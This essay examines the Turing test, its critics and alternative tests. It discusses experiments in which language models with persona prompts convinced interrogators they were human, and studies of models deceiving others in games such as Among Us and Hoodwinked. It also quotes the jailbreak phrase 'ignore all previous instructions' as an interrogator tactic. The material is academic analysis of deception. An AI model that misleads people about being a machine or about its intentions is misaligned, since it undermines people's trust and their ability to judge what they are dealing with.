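To get this far, the witness has to know something about metre, what people find flattering, and a character in a novel, and it has to see that the last question is a trap. Each question depends on the previous answer, so a programmer preparing the answers in advance would have to foresee the whole conversation. A deflection such as "Why do you ask about Mr Pickwick?" might get a program through one question but not through five.

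The interrogator in Turing's better-known sample is much easier on the witness. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* complains that when the witness says it never could write poetry, the interrogator simply goes on to a sum. A few more questions on the subject might have settled the matter. The same essay argues that the mark of thinking is a responsive answer, one that shows an understanding of the remark before it, more than a correct one. The oral examination tests for just that. (Turing's version would be a poor choice today, since so many books and articles repeat it that a language model may well have learnt the answers.)

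When an interrogator can ask anything, the easiest way to seem competent may be to be competent. Addition is a simple example. A program that looked up the sum of any two five-figure numbers would need a table with 8.1 billion entries, one for each ordered pair, while a program that adds column by column takes only a few lines. Storing the answers would be easier if the test consisted of ten known sums, but if it could include any sum, it would be much easier to write a program that really adds.

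If conversation is like addition in this respect, a machine that can discuss any sonnet, novel or joke probably has some general ability to deal with them. That would refute the critics' conclusion that a pass shows no intellectual competence. It wouldn't refute Block, who can grant the competence but deny that it amounts to intelligence. Nor would it show that the machine is competent in the way a person is, since an adding program doesn't understand numbers as a mathematician does.

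### Dennett and Harnad

Dennett defended the unrestricted test on similar grounds in *Can Machines Think?* (1985). He assumed that nothing could win the imitation game without also being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. If so, a conversation can serve as a quick probe of abilities too numerous to test one by one.

Dennett illustrated the idea with a test for great cities. He suggested that a city is great if, on a randomly chosen day, one can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. A place with all four will nearly always have a great deal else, though these four things alone don't make it great. Dennett pointed out that a small town could cheat at little cost by hiring some musicians, some basketball players and a cook, and borrowing a minor Rembrandt.

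The townspeople can cheat because they know what the visitor will look for, whereas a programmer in Turing's game doesn't know what the judge will ask. Dennett therefore insisted that the questions remain unrestricted. Yet the Loebner committee, which he chaired, gave up this protection when it let entrants choose their topics. Dennett told Shieber that for a long time the contest would teach us little about AI, but perhaps something about social psychology.

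In *The Turing Test Is Not a Trick* (1992), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that the aim was to build a system that can do everything a person can do with words, rather than to fool a certain percentage of people for a certain number of minutes. Somebody could correspond with such a system for a lifetime and never have reason to think it was a machine. Since we can't observe other people's minds directly, we judge whether they have minds by what they do, and Harnad saw no good reason to use a stricter standard for a machine that does all the same things.

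This makes evasive chatbots irrelevant, because one like Eugene Goostman couldn't keep up a correspondence for a month, let alone for life. The machine also has much less to fake. If it can really discuss whatever its correspondent brings up, it has to invent a childhood and a body, but it doesn't have to hide that it can't understand. Harnad also ranked harder tests above this one. According to Shieber, the next adds sight, sound and touch to the conversation, and the ones after that also compare the machine's inner workings with a person's.

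Nobody can finish Harnad's test, because it requires a lifetime of letters. It is a good standard for what researchers should try to build, but anyone who wants a verdict has to stop after an hour or a week and infer the rest. Whether the defence succeeds then depends on how quickly questioning can expose a program that only pretends to understand.

### How much skill, and how much time

The table shows how often an evasive program would survive if each question had a fixed chance of exposing it, regardless of what had happened before. The chances of exposure are invented.

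| Number of questions | Small talk (1% chance of exposure each time) | Ordinary questions (10%) | Searching questions (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 59% | 17% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 3% |
| 30 | 74% | 4% | Almost 0% |

An interrogator who makes small talk gains little from extra time. After 30 questions she has only about a one in four chance of having caught the program, while a searching interrogator does better than that with a single question. An interrogator who asks ordinary questions needs time to ask many of them. The robotics expert had time for six, and if each had a 10% chance of exposing an evasive program, the program would survive all six about half the time.

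A program can do better in a real conversation than the table suggests, because one good excuse can explain away many mistakes. Once a judge has decided that Eugene is a foreign child, the next odd answer strengthens that impression when it should weaken it. Something similar happened with the program JFred at the 2014 event. In one of Warwick and Shah's transcripts, a judge mentioned American spelling, and JFred replied with a remark about atheism, then said that everything about her screamed "Child". She confidently judged it to be an American man. The real person in the other conversation had twice told her they didn't know their own name, and she took that person for the machine.

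Judges who can ask any question may not choose good ones, or draw the right conclusion from bad answers. Experts may also overestimate themselves. Warwick and Shah report that an Oxford philosopher and his students took part in nine tests in 2008 and afterwards wrote that the machines had been easy to spot. By Warwick and Shah's account, the group had identified the witnesses correctly in only five. But even Warwick and Shah, who had every reason to be generous to the programs, think it would have been extremely difficult for one of that period to go undetected for twenty minutes.

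People's skill at detecting programs also changes with experience. Shieber cites an argument by Hayes and Ford that people in the 1990s could easily identify programs like ELIZA that would have convinced them 25 years earlier. So even under identical rules, a program that passed in 1966 would have passed a different test from one that passed thirty years later.

This is awkward for defenders of Turing, who wanted average interrogators and a jury without experts on machines. The oral examination may offer a solution. Its examiner needs no knowledge of computers, only a teacher's habit of asking another question when an answer seems to lack understanding. Many people who know nothing about programming have that habit, and organisers could recruit them or teach it to others in an afternoon. The organisers of the contests described above do not seem to have tried either approach.

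### Whether deceiving takes intelligence

Another defence is that the machine's deception counts in its favour, because deliberately deceiving somebody requires understanding what they believe. Many psychologists regard understanding that another person has a false belief as a milestone in children's development, which most children reach at around age four.

The early chatbots did not understand what the people questioning them believed. Eugene relied on Veselov's understanding of other people's beliefs. Veselov had worked out in advance what judges would forgive in a foreign boy of 13, and Eugene then behaved in much the same way with every judge. PARRY responded to what it classified as the interviewer's intentions, but it had no record of what the interviewer believed. The argument that deception takes intelligence therefore applies only to a machine that adapts its story to the person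 it is talking to.

Some language models can choose deceptive answers in simple cases. In *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2024), Thilo Hagendorff gave models short stories, such as one in which a burglar asks which room contains a valuable object. GPT-4 nearly always chose the answer that would send the burglar to the wrong room, while older and smaller models did not. It did worse when the burglar expected a lie, because the right answer then depended on what he believed about the model's intentions. These were single questions with two possible answers, which are far less demanding than an interrogation.

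Hidden-role games are closer to an interrogation, because the deceiver has to answer accusations. In *Hoodwinked* (2023), Aidan O'Gara had language models play a text game in which one player secretly kills the others. After each murder, the survivors discuss who did it and vote to banish someone. The more advanced models were better killers than the smaller ones in 18 of 24 comparisons, seemingly because they were more persuasive in the discussions, not because they moved around the house more cleverly. Within this small family of models, deceptive skill rose with general ability, as the defence would predict.

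In a 2025 study, Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso had 18 models play a text version of Among Us, in which a few impostors among a spaceship's crew try to kill the rest without getting caught. They rated each model separately on how well it deceived as an impostor and how well it detected impostors as a crew member. Models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task, were much better at deceiving than at detecting.

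Both studies measured how well models deceive other models, which may be more gullible than people, or gullible in different ways. The gap between models' skill at deceiving and their skill at detecting deception is still a problem for the defence. If models deceived well because they had a good understanding of what others believe and intend, that understanding should also help them see through an impostor. A model that lies well but detects lies badly may have learnt which stories tend to work, as Veselov had, without being very good at working out what the other players intend.

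## What language models did when they passed

Language models that can mislead other models may still fail to fool a suspicious person, and until recently they usually did. In three-party tests of older language models, interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report what they regard as the first such games in which machines did at least as well as the people they competed against. They released a preprint in March 2025 and published the full study, which added longer games, in May 2026.

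### The games

The interrogator saw two conversations side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, on a screen that looked like a messaging app. Messages could be up to 300 characters. After five minutes at most, she had to say which witness was human, how confident she was, and why. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played four rounds as interrogator and four as human witness, which produced 1,023 games for analysis. The median conversation had eight messages, so a typical interrogator asked each witness about four questions, fewer than the six that the robotics expert asked Eugene Goostman.

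The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, which was included as a check on the interrogators. If the interrogators had picked ELIZA as the human half the time, a 50% win rate for another machine would have shown only that they were guessing.

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each played with two prompts. Both prompts told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also included the instructions that the human witnesses had read, some recent news, and facts the other players would know, such as how much the study paid. The persona prompt added an instruction to play an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture but little about the wider world, uses slang and gives very short replies. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after testing five prompts and seven models in an exploratory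 study. GPT-4o played only with the no-persona prompt.

The table gives the win rates, including those from a later study with 15-minute games.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Online participants, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Online participants, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
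| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, provided that interrogators can still identify ELIZA. This standard is lenient when there are few games, because a real shortfall is hard to detect. GPT-4.5 without a persona met it among the online participants by winning 42% of just 76 games. LLaMa's 45% among the undergraduates is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 55%. The result for GPT-4.5 with a persona is much more secure, since its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups.

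### More time, another language and speech

For the 15-minute study, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 new people through Prolific and did not let them end a game early. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The median conversation grew to 22 messages, but interrogators still did no better than chance at identifying the two language models. Jones and Bergen conclude that a lack of time doesn't explain their earlier results.

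That seems broadly right, but extra time may have helped the interrogators a little. The fairest comparison is with the earlier online participants, against whom LLaMa won 65% of its games and ELIZA 27%. With 15 minutes, these figures fell to 56% and 17%. Either fall could be due to chance, though both are in the expected direction. GPT-5 also won less often than GPT-4.5 had, but the model and the length of the game had both changed, so we can't say why.

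Models may also do worse in Finnish than in English, because they train on much less Finnish. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes 36 three-party games in Finnish. The researchers had predicted that the language and culture would help people identify the machine. Of the judges' final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. These results don't support the prediction, but 36 games are too few to show that the machine was indistinguishable from a person.

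People still seem able to recognize machines by their speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of systems that listen and talk, people correctly classified about 84% of the dialogues between a human and a machine. The machines in Jones and Bergen's experiments benefited from Turing's rule that the witnesses type their answers.

These experiments also don't show how a machine would do against interrogators with more at stake. Jones and Bergen suggest that future studies could recruit experts, pay people for correct verdicts, or let them practise with feedback. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes the results so far as evidence of generic human-likeness, as judged by strangers over a few minutes of text.

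### What the persona changed

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%. The model and its abilities were the same in both conditions, and the main difference was how it presented itself. This is probably the best experimental evidence for the critics' claim that the game rewards misrepresentation.

The result for GPT-4o also supports those who say the game doesn't test intelligence. GPT-4o can explain a poem or write a working computer program, while ELIZA can't tell hating somebody from disliking them. Yet GPT-4o's win rate was 21% and ELIZA's was 23%. Ranking these witnesses' intelligence by win rate would put ELIZA level with GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt well above GPT-4.5 without one.

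One interrogator who picked ELIZA said that the witness was sarcastic, and another didn't think an AI would be so rude. They apparently expected an AI to be polite and helpful, which is how developers train commercial chatbots to behave. That expectation helped ELIZA and probably hurt GPT-4o, which behaved more like a typical chatbot. In Jones and Bergen's earlier two-party test, interrogators judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77% of the time. The two formats are too different for a direct comparison, but GPT-4o's low score in the three-party games probably reflects its manner more than a lack of ability.

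But the persona can't explain everything. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa played the same character from the same kind of prompt, yet GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games and LLaMa won 56%. That gap is too large to put down to chance, so the model matters too. A useful experiment would be to give one persona to many systems, from very weak to very strong, and check whether the win rate rises with general ability. Jones and Bergen didn't try giving ELIZA a teenager's slang, but it seems very unlikely that slang would have made ELIZA win three games out of four.

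Jones and Bergen deny that the need for a persona prompt undermines the pass. They argue that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that ELIZA's behaviour also comes from rules a person wrote. A language model without any prompt would fail for the trivial reason that it might admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the behaviour into a model so that it needs no prompt.

These are good replies to someone who says that the machine didn't really pass, although Turing's warning about machines whose behaviour somebody had arranged in advance might be a reason to give the machine less credit. They don't affect the critics' main point. The teenager's manner, whether it comes from a prompt or from training, changes how often the model wins without making the model any better at mathematics or literature.

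### What the interrogators asked

Interrogators could ask anything, but few tested the witnesses' knowledge or reasoning. Jones and Bergen classified the strategies used in each game, and a game could fall into several categories. In 61% of games the interrogator made small talk, for example about the witness's job or day. In 50% the interrogator asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences, and in 19% asked directly whether the witness was human. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, even counting questions about current events.

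This weakens the argument that success in an unrestricted conversation is evidence of wide competence. Moor's and Dennett's versions depend on what interrogators ask, and in most of these games the interrogators asked only for things a fairly dull person could supply.

The interrogators may have had a sensible reason for this, since their task was to find the human and a hard question is no longer a good way to do it. A clever remark about a sonnet would have been a strong sign of a person in 1950, but today it could easily come from a machine, and from a stranger in a casual chat it may even look suspicious. Jones and Bergen suggest that people now see social intelligence as the human quality that is hardest for machines to imitate. If so, the best questions for identifying a human are no longer the best tests of intelligence.

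The reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts support this. The largest group, 27%, concerned style, such as typing errors or language that sounded human. Another 23% concerned how the conversation flowed. But interrogators were most often correct when they judged by how a witness handled questions or by what the witness didn't know. One identified the human because "They didn't know something that any AI should know." To pass, a machine therefore has to hide much of its knowledge, as Turing expected when he had his machine get sums wrong on purpose.

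Nobody is surprised if the 19-year-old character has never heard of a poem. When GPT-4.5 plays him, his ignorance mostly hides knowledge that the model has, but we know this only because people have tested GPT-4.5 in other ways. In the game, "no idea, never read it" could come from a model that can discuss the poem at length or from a program that can't understand a line of it. Very short replies make the two even harder to tell apart, because they leave little room for a mistake that would expose the weaker program.

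Interrogators were most accurate in games where they said something strange, such as random letters or nonsense words, or tried a jailbreak, a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model abandon its instructions. Jones and Bergen caution that these methods may not be what made interrogators accurate, because skilful interrogators may have been more likely to use them. Even if the methods work, they provide evidence that a witness runs on a prompt, but little evidence of whether it can think. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least effective. People have written so much about being in love, for example, that a model has plenty of text to imitate.

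The students did better than the online participants. They asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but that doesn't seem to be the main reason, because they were more accurate with nearly every strategy. They could also ask about campus slang and places to have lunch. Even so, they chose GPT-4.5 with its persona over a fellow student more than two-thirds of the time. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently made people more accurate.

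### Whether tricks alone could win

Jones and Bergen ask whether the models passed because of "cheap tricks", such as vocabulary that people don't associate with an AI. They concede that the interrogators' attention to style partly supports this explanation. But they reply that each game compares a machine directly with a person. To win half its games, the machine has to seem more human than the person in those games, not merely plausible. They conclude that a model may fail for superficial reasons but can't succeed through tricks alone.

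Comparing the machine with a person makes the game harder, but it doesn't determine what the interrogator pays attention to. If an employer chooses between applicants by their handshakes, the successful applicant has shown that he has a good handshake, however many rivals he beat. Similarly, a machine may beat a person because the interrogator judges them by their slang. The human witnesses also had no coaching. Jones and Bergen say people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old. This is worth testing because it would show how much of GPT-4.5's advantage came from the character.

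Still, a witness needs more than slang to answer an unexpected question. The model has to understand the question well enough to give a relevant answer, and keep its invented life consistent with what it has already said. ELIZA can do neither, and it lost most of its games and did worst in the 15-minute ones. The tricks seem to work only for a system that can already hold a conversation. That counts against the critics' claim that a pass shows no intellectual competence, though chatting about one's weekend takes much less competence than getting through the oral examination Turing described.

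### Humanlikeness

Jones and Bergen interpret the test as a measure of humanlikeness rather than a direct measure of intelligence. They suggest that in 1950, a lack of intelligence looked like the main obstacle to a machine seeming human, so a test of humanlikeness could also serve as a test of intelligence. Machines have since become good at many intellectual tasks, and intelligence alone no longer makes them seem human.

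Interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of how people and AIs behave, so they don't quite measure humanlikeness. GPT-4.5 could beat real people at seeming human because it matched what interrogators expected of a person more closely than many actual people did. Results may change quickly as these expectations change. The same witness could do worse once people have learned to distrust anyone who writes like a terse teenager.

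GPT-4.5's 73% win rate also shows that interrogators could evidently detect some difference between it and a person, although a pass is usually described as meaning that they can't. Anyone who reversed every verdict about GPT-4.5 would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that if two human witnesses competed, the one with the more convincing personality might also win regularly, and nobody would conclude that the other was a machine.

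If this interpretation is correct, critics who object to the game's deception are only partly right. A high score does not directly measure intelligence, but it doesn't measure only deceptive skill either, because honest human witnesses are scored on the same scale. Someone who answers every question truthfully may be very convincing or not convincing at all. The game rewards seeming human, which a person can do honestly but a machine can hardly do without giving the interrogator a false belief.

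### A game about lying

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones says, "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," and adds that they seem to be really good at it. The interrogators asked directly whether a witness was human in only about a fifth of the games, so denying being a machine can't have decided most of them. But small talk about a job or a childhood also invites false answers from a machine that has neither, so a language model had plenty of opportunities to lie, if it can lie at all.

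It is less clear how good the models were at deceiving. A skilled deceiver can work out what the other person expects and adapt to it. The persona prompt didn't test this ability, because the researchers had already worked out how to appear human and written it into the prompt. The prompt without a persona roughly did, since it gave the models only the goal, and GPT-4.5 and LLaMa lost most of their games with it. Bergen says on the same page that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

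The results therefore suggest that these models were good at carrying out a deception someone else had designed but rather poor at designing one. Eugene Goostman also played a character that others had designed, although GPT-4.5 could improvise far more. Jones and Bergen didn't test GPT-5 without a persona, and some newer, more capable models may be able to design a suitable character themselves. If one did, its success would owe less to the researchers, and Jones's remark would fit it better.

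### Impersonating a particular person

It is harder to impersonate somebody the interrogator knows. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Personal Imitation Game, in which all three players know one another. One is the target and behaves naturally, another tries to pass for the target, and the interrogator decides which is which. They talk in a shared chat room for up to ten minutes about an imaginary problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid personal questions unrelated to the topic, because asking what somebody gave you for your birthday would immediately reveal the impersonator.

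Wellyanto and colleagues first had ten groups of three friends play without a machine. The interrogator picked the right person in 17 of 30 games, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The impersonators were all intelligent humans, yet they won 13 games and lost 17, so winning depended on something other than the ability to think, perhaps acting ability, knowledge of the friend, or luck.

They then built a machine to impersonate the study's lead author. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that is no longer available, and could look up relevant passages in an archive of 434,085 messages from about ten years of his conversations. The prompt also contained a description of his writing style, the results of a personality test and a short autobiography. The interrogators were his friends, and nobody told them until afterwards that one of the players was an AI.

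In ten games the machine competed against a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and interrogators chose the machine as the author seven times. In another 20 games it competed against the author himself, and interrogators chose correctly 13 times. Neither result is distinguishable from chance, and Wellyanto and colleagues treat both as only suggestive. The human impersonators had misled interrogators in 43% of their games, and the machine did so in 35% of its games against the author. Turing proposed a similar comparison, in which a machine should cause as many mistakes as a human pretender. But with only 20 games, the machine's true rate could be from about 18% to 57%.

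The machine copied the author's style readily but tended to overdo it. Friends noticed too many emojis and the same greeting three times. It was worse at responding to what people said. One interrogator insulted the witness and became suspicious when he didn't object, because the real author would have argued back. When New Orleans came up, the author mentioned it and a friend recognised a trip they had taken together, but the machine didn't pick up on it in the same exchange. The prompt may have caused some of this, since it told the model to stay on topic. But strangers could not have noticed either failure, because they wouldn't have known how the author reacts to insults or where he had travelled.

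The researchers also did not mention an interrogator, a rival, deception or winning in the prompt. They asked the model to write as this man would, and showed the result to his friends. When they asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, 14 of the 20 friends reported no suspicion. Those 14 were deceived, but the researchers had planned the deception and had not instructed the model to mislead anybody.

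## Versions of the test with equal deception or none

In the imitation game, the machine has to deceive and the human witness doesn't. One way to remove this difference is to have a person deceive too. A more drastic change is to use a test that involves no deception. Either change might make the game fairer or more honest, but it would answer the complaint that the game tests deception rather than intelligence only if the new version were harder for unintelligent machines to pass or easier for intelligent ones.

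### A man and a machine with the same task

Sterrett (1999), in *Turing's Two Tests for Intelligence*, argues that Turing's paper already contains a test with equal deception. In her view, the paper describes two tests, which Turing mistakenly treated as equivalent. She calls them the Original Imitation Game Test and the Standard Turing Test. In the first, a man and a machine each try to pass for a woman in separate rounds, and the experimenter compares how often they succeed. In the second, the machine plays against someone who only has to be himself, and the interrogator tries to identify the human. Sterrett argues that the first test is better, but doesn't claim to know which one Turing meant.

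She explains why in *The Genius of the 'Original Imitation Game' Test*. Much of what people say in conversation is habit and takes little thought, but a man posing as a woman can't rely on his habits. He has to notice when his usual answer would give him away, suppress it, and make up a more suitable one. Sterrett regards this self-criticism as a mark of intelligence. She thinks another deeply ingrained part of a person's life would work as well as gender.

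She also thinks the scoring makes the interrogator's skill matter less. Suppose careful interrogators mistake the man for the woman in 10% of his rounds and the machine for the woman in 10% of its rounds, while careless ones make each mistake 40% of the time. The machine's rate matches the man's with both groups. In the standard test, however, replacing careful interrogators with careless ones could turn a failure into a pass.

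This works only if the questions that catch men also catch machines. An interrogator who types gibberish may unmask a program, but a man posing as a woman will probably react to gibberish much as a woman would. The comparison can also set a very low standard. Sterrett counts it as an advantage that a machine could outdo the man, and gives the example of a man who succeeds 1% of the time and a machine that succeeds 3% of the time. That machine would still fail 97% of the time, which doesn't show much resourcefulness. She says a machine can't outdo a person in the standard test, but GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt has since won most of its games against people. Those people had no comparable task, however.

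Sterrett compares her preferred test to *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and a panel tried to pick the real one. In a January 1964 episode, the real man was a professional sponge diver. A panellist asked one of the impostors to name the most dangerous enemy he met when diving, and he answered that it was the divers' own carelessness. When she pressed him to name a living creature, he mentioned sharks and barracuda but said that nothing was really dangerous. Sterrett found this laughable, yet three of the four panellists voted for him. She sees some resourcefulness in the answer, because he knew what the panel would expect to hear about the sea. But he succeeded by dodging a question and relying on his questioners' ignorance, much as Eugene Goostman did.

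It is also unclear whether the task demands the same of a machine as of a man. A language model has learned from text by both women and men, so writing as a woman need not go against its habits. Its most obvious habit is the courteous, well-informed manner that preference training gives it. Without a persona prompt, GPT-4.5 had to suppress that manner unaided, so its much lower win rate in those games seems closer to what Sterrett wants to measure.

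Pantsar agrees that Sterrett's version is fairer than the standard one but objects that it still rests on deception. In *Imitating Gender as a Measure for Artificial Intelligence*, Shah and Warwick object that there is no experimental evidence that Sterrett's version is a better test of intelligence. They also think it relies on stereotypes about women and would encourage developers to build systems that simulate a man pretending to be a woman. In one of their experiments, an interrogator mistook a female cybernetics student for a man, and they attribute the mistake to assumptions about what men and women study. Sterrett can reply that the test doesn't have to be about gender, but a test based on nationality or occupation would presumably invite stereotypes too.

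Shah and Warwick also point out that Sterrett's interrogator wouldn't know the real purpose of the game, since her only task is to find the woman. The interrogator would have agreed to let a witness mislead her about its gender, but not about whether it was human. Requiring the man and the machine to deceive equally may therefore mean deceiving the interrogator more.

### Machines that also judge

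In *The Meta-Turing Test*, Toby Walsh proposes making every participant a judge. In one version, humans and machines each talk to every other participant and then say whether each partner was a human or a machine. In another, every participant judges imitation games between pairs of one human and one machine.

A machine passes if the human participants consistently take it for a human and it reliably recognises the machines that they recognise. For the paired form, Walsh suggests that people should pick the machine as the human half the time. When the machine is judging between a human and a machine that doesn't fool people, it should pick the human every time, or perhaps 90% of the time. It isn't penalised for failing to recognise a machine that does fool people. Otherwise, a machine that had passed might fail just because somebody replaced one of its rivals with a better program.

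The second requirement is meant to discourage evasion. Eugene Goostman could survive for five minutes by changing the subject, but that doesn't reveal what the other party is. Under Walsh's rules, a program has to ask something useful and interpret the reply. The models that played Among Us were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception, so these rules would probably be harder for them than Turing's.

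Walsh considers whether a programmer could cheat by adding a routine to a deceptive chatbot that asks everyone the same test questions. He hopes that the human participants would notice. They probably would, but software could instead estimate from a partner's wording whether it was a machine, without asking any questions, and the people in the conversation would not see this happening. An evasive chatbot with such a detector might meet both requirements without either part understanding anything.

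Some of Walsh's smaller rules may do more to stop evasion. He proposes that machines imitate college-educated adults, which rules out posing as a 13-year-old boy, and that an outside judge choose the topics, which makes whimsy harder to sustain. He also suggests 30-minute conversations and at least a dozen humans and a dozen machines. Organisers could adopt all of these rules in an ordinary Turing test.

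A machine taking Walsh's test must still pass for human. Walsh has separately proposed a law against designing machines that people could mistake for humans, and he accepts that machines taking his test may need an exemption. But a program can detect other machines without deceiving anyone, so passing his test would depend a little less on impersonation than passing Turing's does.

### A newcomer to the community

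Pantsar keeps the hidden identity but drops impersonation as the aim. His community-based intelligence test has three stages:

1. **Introduction.** The organisers enter an AI system into an existing online community in the way a new human member would join. They may give it a name, an email address and even a university affiliation.
2. **Interaction.** The system does what the other members do. In a community of mathematicians, it would write papers containing proofs and discuss them with colleagues, perhaps for a couple of years.
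3. **Evaluation.** The organisers find out whether the members recognised it as a machine. If it joined alongside new human members, they reveal that one newcomer was a computer and ask which. If it joined alone, they may ask members to rate one another's intelligence, and the system passes if they rate it no lower than the rest.

The developers train the system to produce good mathematics, not to make people think it is human. It may learn by copying human mathematicians, as children learn by copying adults, but its task is then much the same as everybody else's. Pantsar also expects communities to be fairly good at excluding incompetent members, because they have their own reasons to do so. This seems right, at least for mathematicians. They would check the proofs and ask about the gaps, and an evasive chatbot would have to pass these checks for years instead of minutes.

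Unlike Turing's interrogator, the community members in Pantsar's test don't consent to it, since they learn about the machine and the test only at the evaluation. He says this secrecy is essential. He concedes that without it anyone could expose the system by asking whether it was a computer, since nobody would have trained it to deceive. He thinks the question would be unusual in a community that suspected nothing. If somebody did ask it, that would already show suspicion, and the system would fail.

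So an intelligent machine that tells the truth can still fail this test because of one question. Less direct questions could also cause trouble, since within two years a colleague is likely to ask where the newcomer studied or suggest meeting at a conference. The system could invent an answer, which brings back the impersonation Pantsar wanted to remove, or it could admit what it was and fail, however good its mathematics. It might also attract suspicion by proving theorems much faster than anyone else, and would then have to hold back results, as Turing's machine pauses before answering a sum.

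This difficulty arises partly because a machine passes the test when the members fail to recognise it as one. A journal could instead tell its referees that machines had written some of the submissions, remove all the authors' names, and ask only how good the mathematics was. This would keep the blinding that Pantsar admires in Turing's proposal without giving anybody a false belief. But it would lose the long informal contact between colleagues, and referees might mark down any paper they suspected a machine had written. Pantsar has no plans to carry out his own test, and says that many practical and ethical questions would have to be addressed first.

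### Asking the questions

In Damassino's Questioning Turing Test, the machine asks the questions, so it can't succeed by dodging them. One player thinks of a famous person, and the machine tries to work out who it is from "yes" and "no" answers. In other rounds, a human asks the questions. Sterrett describes the scoring, which covers whether the questioner finds the right person, how few questions it needs, and how humanlike its questions are. A questioner who eliminates half the candidates with each question can pick one person out of 2²⁰, or about a million, with 20 questions, while one who asks at random will usually need many more.

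The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that Turing's test needed this repair. It argues that contests may have attracted programs built to fool judges, but that the organisers were giving prizes to entries that plainly didn't pass, which is a fault in the contests. This is a fair defence of Turing, though it doesn't help anyone designing the next contest.

A machine still gains by seeming human as long as the scoring rewards humanlike questions. Sterrett therefore suggests dropping that criterion and comparing only the successes of people and machines. The test would then require no deception, and a machine could openly beat a human.

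In Damassino's own trial, the machine was Akinator, an online program that plays this guessing game and improves from its users' answers. Visitors to the National Museum of Scotland thought of the famous figures. Akinator guessed the right person in 86% of its games, while human questioners did so in 26% of theirs. Akinator would win easily on Sterrett's scoring, but it can do hardly anything except guess what people are thinking of. Damassino's original scoring handles this case better, because participants took Akinator for a human in only 20% of its games, but it restores the requirement to seem human.

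A wider range of enquiries would help more. Pantsar mentions that the machine might question people as a doctor or a detective does, and a program built to guess celebrities would be useless for either task. The less predictable the kind of enquiry, the less a specialised program can gain from preparation. Dennett gave the same reason for insisting on unrestricted questions in Turing's game.

### Making something new

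Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace Test in 2001 as a test of creativity. It is named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's planned computing machine had no pretensions to originate anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a machine passes if it meets three conditions. It produces some output, such as a story. The output comes from processes the machine can repeat, not from a lucky hardware fault. And the designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, can't explain how the machine produced it by appealing to its architecture, stored knowledge and core functions.

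The machine can announce that it is a machine and still pass. The third condition is the problem, because the test doesn't specify how detailed the explanation has to be. As the same entry points out, nobody can explain every step of a long and complex program, so if a full explanation is required, passing is too easy. If a rough explanation is enough, such as that the machine took in some text and processed it, people might fail too, because we can explain what they do just as roughly.

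Large language models make the first problem worse. Their developers know the architecture and the training method but often can't say why a model chose one sentence over another. A repeatable and baffling arithmetic mistake might then meet all three conditions as well as a good poem would. The test seems to measure how little the designer understands, which is a poor measure of the machine's understanding. Turing remarked in 1948 that we are less tempted to see intelligence in something we can explain, and the test makes that tendency a rule for attributing intelligence.

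Mark Riedl's 2014 revision, Lovelace 2.0, depends on what the machine makes rather than on what its designer can explain. A judge asks for a work such as a story or a picture and sets conditions it must meet. In an example from *The Meta-Turing Test*, a boy loves a girl who loves his twin brother. The twins exchange identities, and she realises she loved the first twin all along. The machine passes if the judge considers the result as novel and creative as an average unskilled person's work.

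This is a more useful test, because the judge can choose conditions that the programmer didn't foresee. To write a story about the twins, a machine has to keep track of who each character believes the other to be. But the standard is modest, and a judge may find it hard to tell a new idea from a competent rearrangement of familiar ones. Knowing that a machine wrote the story may also make her less generous. The organisers could remove the authors' names, as in the journal example, without telling her anything false. Walsh suggests another version in which participants set one another these tasks and then guess who is human, but the machine would then have to impersonate a human again.

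### Winograd schemas

The multiple-choice questions that Levesque and colleagues proposed in place of conversation go furthest in removing both deception and human judgement. They are called Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, and each consists of a pair of sentences that differ in a word or phrase. *The Meta-Turing Test* gives this example:

- "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Which of the two objects is too big?
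- The same sentence with "small" in place of "big". Which of the two objects is too small?

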